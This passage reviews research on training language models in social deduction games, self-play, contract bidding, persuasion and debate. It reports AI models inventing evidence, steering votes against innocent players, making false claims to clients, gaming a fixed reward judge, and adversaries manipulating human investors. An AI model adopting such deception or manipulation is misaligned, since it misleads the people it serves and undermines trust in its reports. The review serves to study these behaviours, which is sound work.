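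Before training, crewmates won fewer than 20% of their games. Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won twice as often as those trained only with the game's ordinary rewards. Most of the improvement came from listening, and adding the speaking reward made a relatively small difference. Even without the speaking reward, crewmates that learned to listen better also shared their suspicions more usefully.

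Sarkar and colleagues then trained each side in turn against earlier versions of the other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% across training runs, and imposters trained to mislead did not reduce it significantly. The imposters copied the way crewmates talked and accused someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Untrained imposters used the same tactic to a lesser extent.

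The crewmates also made false statements, often inventing evidence against the real imposter, because the speaking reward depends on whether listeners suspect the right player, not on whether the message is true. Some of these statements may have been memory errors, which are common in small models. Still, rewarding a speaker for giving others one true belief can encourage it to make false statements about other things.

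When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found a much simpler strategy, which was to stay silent in discussions and vote out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won almost every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that knew about it or with a crewmate that didn't. To prevent such private conventions, the researchers kept one crewmate frozen throughout training.

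### Win-or-lose rewards in six games

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compare many kinds of reward in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first trained a language model to play as one player, whose role varied, while frozen language models played the others. The reward was 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost.

| Game | Average reward in training | Reward at the end |
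|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | About the same as at the start |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50, after a peak of 0.75 |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39, up from 0.23 |
| Werewolf | Not given | 0.38, after a peak of 0.88 |

Agents sometimes learned a good strategy during training and then lost it. The result of a game is weak evidence of whether any one message was good, since a player can make the right accusation and lose because nobody listens, or say something foolish and win because of someone else's vote.

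When the researchers trained the model in one fixed Avalon role at a time, only the Assassin clearly improved. Its reward depends heavily on a single guess about who Merlin is. The trained Assassin wrote less and less, often just agreeing with the others until it was time to guess. Even a plain win-or-lose reward can therefore teach a model to infer other players' roles, if winning depends on that skill.

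### Rewards for reading and for influence

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded particular skills directly. To train a model to read other players, they showed it part of a game and had it infer the hidden teams in Avalon or the Werewolves in Werewolf.

The paper used two tasks for influence. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf does. It chose an innocent player and tried to get the others to vote for that player instead. In Avalon, the model wrote one message about a proposed team, and the other players voted once without seeing it and again after reading it. The table compares the beginning and end of training. The paper gives the gains in influence as percentages, which probably means percentage points.

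| Model | Reading in Avalon | Reading in Werewolf | Votes steered to an innocent player | Team votes that went the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 | +11.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 | +3.2 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | — | 0.29 → 0.38 | +28.7 | +16.3 |

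The Avalon scores for identifying roles are less impressive than they look if the games had five players, because calling everyone Resistance would score 0.60. But the models also learned to use evidence as it built up over a game. In one Werewolf run, Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the Werewolves on the first day of the game rose from 0.42 to 0.53 during training, while its score on the third day rose from 0.34 to 0.75.

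Only the Minion task specifically tests whether a model can mislead others, since a message about an Avalon team may be honest. Three of the five models barely improved at it, but DeepSeek-7B learned it well, and the Werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0. In four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of votes the model steered rose by 7.0 to 26.3. Training can teach a model to turn a group against an innocent player, at least when the group consists of frozen language models that cannot learn to distrust it.

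### Training a whole team

In their last set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together. The reward combined reading, influence and useful events such as voting out a Werewolf. It did not include winning, though villagers win by voting out Werewolves. The trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

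The trained villagers from nine-player Werewolf also beat Werewolves played by nine other language models. Their win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, so they had not just learned the weaknesses of one opponent. But copies of the trained model played every villager, so they may have relied on private conventions like the crewmates' silence in Among Us, which can defeat many different opponents as long as all the teammates share them. A fairer test would put a person or an unfamiliar model on the villagers' team.

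Evaluators read transcripts of nine-player games, including the villagers' private reasoning, without knowing whether the villagers had been trained. Each version received 89 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Correct strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
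| Humanlike play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The improvement in humanlike play was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), but the other improvements were. The trained models still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited people, but they also mention a "scalable evaluator" from the same model family as one of the opponents, so a language model may have given some of the ratings. The evaluators rated villagers, who mostly use their influence to expose Werewolves, and never played against those villagers.

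### How untrained models mislead

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, a language model with no training in the game. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or evasive talk), 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest.

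Games with more ejections also had more equivocation, perhaps because players became evasive under suspicion or because longer games contained more talk. Imposters won most of the games, but apparently not because of what they said, since no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

Gemini agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. But vagueness is weak evidence of deception, because language models often hedge when they are not being deceptive, and a vague answer may not change what the listener believes. Llama 3.2 is also much less capable than current models, which may lie more often or more effectively. Still, Milkowski and Weninger show that giving a language model a reason to mislead does not necessarily make it good at misleading.

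### Reading others is easier to learn

These experiments differ in whom the agents trained against, and in whether their listeners could adapt.

| Experiment | Trained against | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole in Avalon | Itself | None |
| Rescue the General | Itself, in all roles | None |
| Werewolf with a trained choice of statements | Itself, past versions and fixed language models | Pretraining on human text |
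| Among Us with listening and speaking rewards | Earlier versions of the other side, with one frozen teammate | Pretraining on human text |
| Six games with reading and influence rewards | Frozen language models | Pretraining on human text |
| Among Us with Llama 3.2 | No training in the game | Pretraining on human text |

Agents have so far learned to infer other players' roles more readily than to mislead other players, partly because inferring roles is easier to reward. The game software stores every player's role, so it can check a guess immediately, whereas a misleading message earns a reward only if other players believe it and act on it.

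Adaptive listeners cannot fully explain the difference. The imposters in Among Us faced crewmates that were learning to resist them, but the Minion's listeners were frozen, which should have made them easier to fool. Even so, four of the five models improved less at steering votes than at identifying Werewolves, while DeepSeek-7B showed the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough because the two scores measure different things.

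Inferring other players' roles accurately can also make influence more effective. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues gave villagers in Werewolf different instructions. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with no special instructions and 12% when told to plan how to influence the others, perhaps because it rallied them against innocent players. It won 34% when told both to plan its influence and to work out the hidden roles.

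## Whether skills and deceptive habits learned in games carry over to other tasks

An agent that does well in training may keep its skill against new opponents, in new games, or in tasks that are not games. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. The buyer that learned to haggle over Amazon products also got good prices from a seller it had not encountered in training, but it was still haggling over a price. Similarly, a persuader facing an unfamiliar listener is still trying to persuade. Improving at mathematics by playing poker would require the skill to transfer much further.

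Deceptive habits might carry over too. In Kuhn poker, a model learns that bluffing with a jack, the lowest card, is sometimes a good strategy. If it learned from this that misleading others is useful in general, it might later exaggerate to a customer who isn't expecting a bluff.

### SPIRAL: from three small games to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three games and then tested them on mathematics and science questions. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently. The models had pretraining on human text but saw no human games, and they trained only against themselves. Training works as follows:

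1. The software picks a game, and one model plays both seats. Its instructions tell it which seat it is playing.
2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
3. At the end, the winner gets a reward R of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. This makes even the negotiation zero-sum.
4. For each seat in each game, the software keeps a running average b of past rewards. It updates the average and works out how much better or worse than usual the result was:

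   b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b

5. If A is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that seat more likely, including the reasoning. If A is negative, training makes it less likely.

The seats need separate averages because they are not equally good. If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.5, a win from that seat counts for about 0.5 and a loss for about −1.5, while a win from the second seat counts for about 1.5. Without this correction, the model gets credit for having the better seat. When Liu and colleagues left out the correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning, and the text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its math score fell from 35% to 12%.

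With the correction, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight benchmarks. A larger version gained 10.1 points. Models that had already received more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base.

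| Training | Opponent | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games won by a larger model | None | 39.7% |
| Kuhn poker | Frozen Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Kuhn poker | Frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| Kuhn poker | Itself | 43.4% |
| All three games | Itself | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | None | 46.0% |
| Mathematics problems, then all three games | Itself | 48.1% |

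Playing a frozen opponent taught the model little beyond how to beat that opponent. Its win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark average fell slightly. Imitation helped about half as much as self-play, and doubling the number of example games made no difference. Ordinary training on mathematics problems did slightly better than training on the games, but it needs problems with known answers.

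Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's published code in *STRATAGEM* and got less consistent results. On the Minerva Math problems, the trained model scored 42.3% and the untrained one 24.3%, a larger gain than SPIRAL reports. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, whereas SPIRAL reports a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The competition set has only 40 problems, so the five-point drop amounts to two answers. SPIRAL averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which makes its figure less noisy, but the rerun is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

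### New games, including one about lying

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on three games they had not trained on. In Snake, players steer around a grid and try not to crash. In Pig Dice, players roll repeatedly for points but lose the turn's points if they roll a one. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then has to pick the true one. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

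| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-following version, no game training | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

The rise from 49.6% to 84.0% in Truth and Deception is weak evidence that self-play teaches a general skill at deceiving, because most of the rise also appears in the model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information and nothing to lie about. The instruction-following version, which had no game training, comes close as well. The base model's 0.2% in a dice game suggests that it could barely follow the rules, so much of what it learned in training was probably how to read instructions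 and give a valid answer.

Training on negotiation may have taught a more specific skill. When models trained on different games played one another at Truth and Deception, the model trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games, the one trained on tic-tac-toe won 48.7%, and the one trained on poker won 45.4%. The poker model did worst even though it was the only one trained on a game built around bluffing. A model can win either by misleading the other player or by detecting the other player's deception, and the win rates don't separate the two.

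Self-play helped with harder versions of the training games. In a negotiation with eight resources instead of five, SPIRAL's model won 31.0% of its games, compared with 8.7% for a model trained to imitate a larger one. In poker with five cards, SPIRAL's model won 50.1% and the imitation model won 28.6%.

### MARSHAL: adding a cooperative game

SPIRAL's games are all competitive, and its benchmarks test one model working alone. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, then tested whether it had become better at working with other agents.

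MARSHAL also keeps the two seats separate, but it gives each turn its own credit. If rₖ is the reward on turn k and K is the last turn, the credit for turn k is

Aₖ = (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K) − the average of such sums for that seat

In Hanabi, both players earn a point whenever either plays a correct card. A hint on turn 5 can therefore get credit for a card played on turn 6, but not for one played on turn 3. The rewards also include a small bonus for a valid move, a large penalty for an invalid one, and a term that encourages short answers.

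The model trained on all three games improved at harder games that were not in its training, by 28.7% in Leduc hold'em (a slightly larger poker game) and 22.9% in a bigger version of Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues then placed their models in two existing systems in which agents solve problems together. In MAD, agents argue for different answers in front of a judge. In AutoGen, an assistant works on the problem with another agent that stands in for the user. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

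| Training | Alone | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| SPIRAL | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three MARSHAL games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The gains of three to three and a half points are modest but appear in both systems. The largest gain, ten points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The debate scores fit this conclusion, but in the cooperative system the model trained on poker did exactly as well as the one trained on Hanabi.

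An analysis of failed debates offers some evidence that the model learned to work with others. After training, failures such as ignoring another agent or drifting off task fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%.

MARSHAL's fixed-opponent test had a more extreme result than SPIRAL's. A model that learned Kuhn poker against a frozen expert scored zero in all five other games. An invalid move ends the game, so the model may have scored zero because it could no longer make valid moves outside poker. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a frozen expert was better than the self-play version at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi.

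### Strategy or practice in reasoning

The games contain little strategy that could carry over to other tasks. Kuhn poker alone produced most of SPIRAL's gain, yet its equilibrium consists of a few betting rates that have no use in algebra. The model may instead have carried over the habit of working through a problem in writing before answering, which it practised on every turn.

Liu and colleagues looked for shared habits by using GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics attempts. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics attempts, where they are less often useful. The similar rates of working through cases are consistent with habits spreading from poker to mathematics, but this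 method is common in mathematics anyway.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *GameSmith*. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play games against itself, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the results. For comparison, they had the larger model solve logic, tracking and mathematics problems that were not games, and trained the smaller one on an equal amount of that text. They also had a language model write 26 new games, which, with SPIRAL's three, made 29 groups of games.

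| What Qwen3-4B-Base imitated | Average on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% |
| Moves from the 29 groups of games, without the reasoning | 28.8% |
| SPIRAL's three games, with reasoning | 60.6% |
| Problems that were not games, with reasoning | 60.8% |
| The 29 groups of games, with reasoning | 62.5% |

The three games and the ordinary problems were almost equally useful. Learning the moves without the reasoning made the model much worse, so the games seem to have helped this model mainly as practice in reasoning. Ordinary problems worked better for Mistral-Nemo, a model from another company. They raised its score from 43.1% to 53.7%, while its score after training on SPIRAL's games was 42.7%.

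Training on a wider variety of games also raised the average, from 59.1% with four groups of games to 63.5% with 23, when the amount of training text was held constant. Much of the advantage over SPIRAL's games was in mathematics, perhaps because scoring in many of the new games involves arithmetic.

After the imitation stage, Li and colleagues added self-play with reinforcement learning, which raised the score from 60.6% to 62.5% with SPIRAL's games, and from 62.5% to 64.9% with the larger collection and a better way of estimating the average result. Self-play added about two points, compared with 15 to 17 from imitation. It contributed more in SPIRAL, and might do so in other models that have not first learned from a stronger one.

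Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins is a poor way to teach reasoning that carries over. A model that wins because it knows a king beats a queen gets the same reward as one that lists the possibilities and calculates the value of each. Their method replaces the credit A with

A · φ + 0.2ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, is GPT-4's rating of how general the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, is its rating of how well the reasoning develops over the game. The resulting model beat their rerun of SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks. This supports the view that the style of reasoning matters more than the result of the game, although the improvement now depends partly on GPT-4's judgement.

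### Self-play without a game

If games mainly provide practice, a model might do without them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between two roles. As the Challenger it wrote requests, and as the Solver it wrote several answers to each. A separate, fixed reward model scored the answers. The Solver's credit for an answer was that answer's score minus V, the average score for the request, while the Challenger's reward was −V. The Challenger therefore got a higher reward for requests that the Solver handled badly. Early in training it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and later it asked for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

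The method made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about as good at following instructions as ordinary reinforcement learning with existing requests did. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's in 40.6% of cases, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training. (Against itself, the original model would win a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses.)

Without a game, however, no rule determines who won. In some runs with an earlier reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well but was useless to a person. Kuba and colleagues reduced such problems by adding a quality score to both roles' rewards, so that the contest was no longer zero-sum. The Python answers show that self-play can teach a model to score well with a fixed judge instead of doing the task, although they were not lies. If the judge rewards convincing answers, self-play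 could encourage false ones in the same way.

### A bidding contest

To find out whether deception learned in games carries over, researchers would need to give agents ordinary tasks in which lying would help, both before and after game training. The tests in SPIRAL, MARSHAL and *GameSmith* measure correct answers and wins, which are weak evidence of honesty. Other researchers study agents that change their own instructions to compete better.

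In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a shopping website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but needs $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both limits. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also served as an auditor, comparing their statements with the private facts.

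After a session of up to five rounds, a bidder read the transcript and the result, considered what had gone wrong, and rewrote its own instructions once. Its weights did not change, so this was not self-play or reinforcement learning, and the client did not learn to be more suspicious. The table shows results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after |
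|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |

The bidders made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, and revision added only four to eight percentage points. Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, but the high starting rate is more important than the increase. It shows that commercial models from 2025 misstated facts to a client without being told to, at least in scenarios where honesty would probably have lost them the bid.

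The increase in contracts won is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. The two bidders' win rates in those contests add up to at most 16%, because the client usually chose neither. In contests with several rounds, the two rates add up to 100% even without any revision, so an average bidder wins half the time. If the revised bidders competed over several rounds, the longer format alone could explain the increase.

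The paper also reports that a larger share of the bidders' turns contained false claims after revision. In the single-proposal contests, each session has only one turn, so by the paper's definitions this share should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but the two figures differ widely. The increase is therefore weak evidence that bidders became more deceptive.

### Honest and deceptive strategies on new contracts

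Ying and colleagues also gave some bidders guidance on how to revise their instructions. One version told them to win by being the best option and not to lie. Another encouraged deception and told them to win at all costs. Three models (Gemini, Qwen and Kimi) developed a strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine others.

Before revision, the models won 11% to 22% of the new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with the deceptive strategy, and Qwen won 67% with the honest one. The paper concludes that deception is a general skill that carries over better than honesty. But there were only nine new scenarios, so the gap between 100% and 67% is three contracts, and the supposedly honest strategy still won far more often than the models did before revision.

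All the bidders in this comparison, including those later told not to lie, had instructions that allowed them to misrepresent their abilities. In the sessions analysed, Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session after honest guidance, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. Because bidders given honest guidance still made false claims, the comparison is between two kinds of guidance rather than between honesty and deception.

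GPT-4o's judgements of the conversations seem reasonable. Human experts chose the same winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions and largely agreed with it about which turns were deceptive. But the experts, like GPT-4o, chose a winner from the conversation alone. A real client could ask for references, refuse to pay for late work or warn others, so a strategy that wins every contract here might not keep winning them in practice.

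The nine new tasks were also bids for contracts, so even a large advantage for deception would show only that it carries over to new clients, not to other kinds of work. The bidders' explanations are more relevant to the worry about poker. Kimi described misleading claims about its alternatives as "bluffing" and as normal in bargaining. That defence might cover a claim about a rival offer, but not a promise to finish in 14 days when the work takes 21. Kimi's weights never changed, so it did not learn the excuse by playing games in this experiment. The excuse most likely came from the human text Kimi was trained on, in which people use it too.

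## Training for persuasion and the evidence from human listeners

Success is harder to measure in persuasion than in Go, where a program can instantly determine the winner of a finished game from the rules. A persuader succeeds by changing what someone believes, so the training software has to measure the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and the listener's answers may be careless or insincere.

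Software can't simulate a human listener as exactly as it simulates a Go board, and people respond too slowly to train on. The persuasive conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lasted nine minutes on average. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and holding that many nine-minute conversations one after another would take 84 years. Researchers have therefore mostly trained persuaders on language models that stand in for the listener.

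### Scoring a listener's stated opinion

The simplest substitute is to ask the simulated listener for its opinion. Cheng and You took claims from collections of online debates and had a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rate its position on each one on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, then argued for the claim and was rewarded by the number of points the listener's rating moved. The table shows the average movement after three rounds of argument, with ranges covering two training algorithms.

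| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B, not used in training | 1.34 | 1.58 to 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not used in training | 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.87 |

The gain carried over well to Mistral but barely to Qwen. With the original listener, the gain was at most 0.09 points on topics from debate.org but at least 0.23 on claims from Perspectrum, another collection of online debates. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the same listener by 1.27 points without this training.

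The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before training, the small persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama. If three language models of similar size differ this much, we can't assume that any of them responds as people do.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. The participants said they mostly were. Nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves, and the arguments they read came from DeepSeek-R1, not from the trained model.

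### Listeners that reason in different ways

People weigh evidence differently from one another, and often differently from what probability theory prescribes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built listeners around equations that psychologists and economists use to describe these differences. One of the equations, for a court that has to decide whether a defendant is guilty, is

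new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. With α = β = 1, the listener reasons exactly as probability theory requires. If it starts at even odds and hears evidence with a strength of 4, its odds of guilt become 4 to 1, or 80%. A listener with β = 0.5 underreacts and reaches only 2 to 1, or 67%. Another type of listener averages the correct answer with its starting belief, and ends up at 65% if it gives them equal weight.

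The persuasion game used criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, with the persuader as the prosecution and the listener as the court. Large language models could follow the equations when given them as instructions. Small models could not, but reinforcement learning reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings of the equations not used in training.

Small persuaders trained with a mixture of listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only with listeners who reasoned correctly. These are relative gains, so a persuader that would have moved a listener by 10 points might move it by 10.25 to 11.2. The advantage remained when GPT-5-mini was the listener. Varied practice also helped in Overcooked, by a larger amount. The researchers did not test the persuaders on people, and human participants only checked the labels for the strength of each piece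 of evidence.

### Reading a listener's predictions

As in Among Us, a reward at the end of the conversation doesn't show which messages worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* by looking at the listener's probabilities after every turn. The listener was a frozen Qwen3-14B model with a hidden profile that gave it one of four reasons to resist: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings.

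After each reply, the software copies the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions for the listener. Does the persuader understand its worries? Is the persuader persuasive? Is it more open to the proposal than before? The software reads off the probabilities that the listener would answer "yes" or "no", then deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the real conversation. If B is the average of p(yes) − p(no) over the three questions, the reward for turn t is

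(B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader gains nothing by making the conversation longer. With the trained persuader, B typically rose from nearly −1 to about 0.7, for a total reward of about 0.85.

The persuader earns a further 3 points if the final decision is full acceptance and 1 if it is acceptance subject to a check, but loses 1 point for no decision and 3 for rejection. A judge model can raise or lower this score by up to 2 points depending on how well the persuader chose its strategy. A weight λ sets how much the turn-by-turn rewards count relative to the outcome. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of this reward and tested it in 120 new scenarios, in areas such as healthcare and financial advice.

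| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no persuasion training | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for the decision only | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, turn-by-turn rewards only | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, all rewards, λ = 0.5 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, all rewards, λ = 1 | 30.0% |

When trained only on turn-by-turn rewards, the persuader learned to make the listener receptive but not to get a commitment. The best version mostly turned undecided listeners into willing ones. It did not reduce outright rejections, which stood at 9.2%. It usually opened by asking about the listener's concerns, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a commitment, much as a competent salesperson would.

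In a smaller test with 60 scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance from 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% of those played by the model it had trained with. It did better with each listener model than the three untrained persuaders in the same test. But all the listeners were language models following the researchers' psychological rules, and the persuader was not tested on people. None of Liu and colleagues' three questions was about honesty or pressure, although they suggest adding one about pressure.

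### Adversaries that steered real people

Three years before chatbots made persuasion training practical on a large scale, a group of researchers had already trained programs on simulated people and shown that they worked on real ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used games without conversation and proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions.
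2. They trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from what had happened so far.
3. They froze this network and trained an adversary on it through reinforcement learning, with a reward for producing the behaviour they wanted.
4. They let the adversary run the game for new players.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People behind the model | People tested | Result |
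|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose left or right | Which choices would pay | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target side 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key, except at a rare signal | When the rare signal appeared | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

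In the first game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it could not simply put more rewards on the target side. It learned to put rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other side when the player was unlikely to choose it. Players therefore saw most of the target's rewards and missed many of the others.

In the key-pressing game, the adversary could not see how the player was doing. It moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people tend to make mistakes, but kept them far enough apart that players did not become alert.

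In the investment game, the player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any amount to the adversary. That amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. Training had favoured the generous early repayments because they led people to expect more, which was profitable for the adversary. This is deception without words, and it comes close to manipulation because the investors are unlikely to have endorsed the result. The same method can also be used for better ends. A second adversary, rewarded for equal earnings, played 155 other people and reduced the gap between their earnings and its own.

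The adversary's success depended largely on its model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the first game against a standard learning algorithm instead of the network that imitated people. When they tested it on that network, the network chose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on it. Most of the effect disappeared when the adversary trained against the wrong kind of opponent, even in a game with two buttons. A persuader that practises only on copies of itself could have the same problem.

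Later work extends the method to teams. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then attacked the team it was supposed to help. The 25 human teams scored lower than projected from their first ten rounds, and an attacker trained on a data-driven model of people did more damage than one trained on a model from cognitive science. Other researchers are looking for defences. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues replace the network that imitates people with one small enough to interpret, and they propose a way to check whether a system's rewards are secretly steering its users.

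### Debate before a judge

Debate makes persuasion more like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether models that learn to win such debates also help the judge find the truth.

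The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debater, Llama-3-8B, first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself, with the judge's confidence in its side as the reward. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human judgements, and it was not updated while the debaters trained.

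The researchers rewarded the debaters only for winning, whether or not their assigned answer was right. After self-play, the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions was four percentage points higher than before.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant" that argued unopposed for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate.

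Training increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96%. The consultant quoted less after training, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters' win rates with the training judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

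These differences are good reason to think that the result depends on having an opponent. If repeating a claim confidently works equally well for true and false answers, it gives neither debater an advantage when both do it. Evidence favors the debater defending the right answer, because the story usually contains more evidence for that answer. A consultant has no opponent who could present better evidence, so training can keep rewarding tactics like confident repetition.

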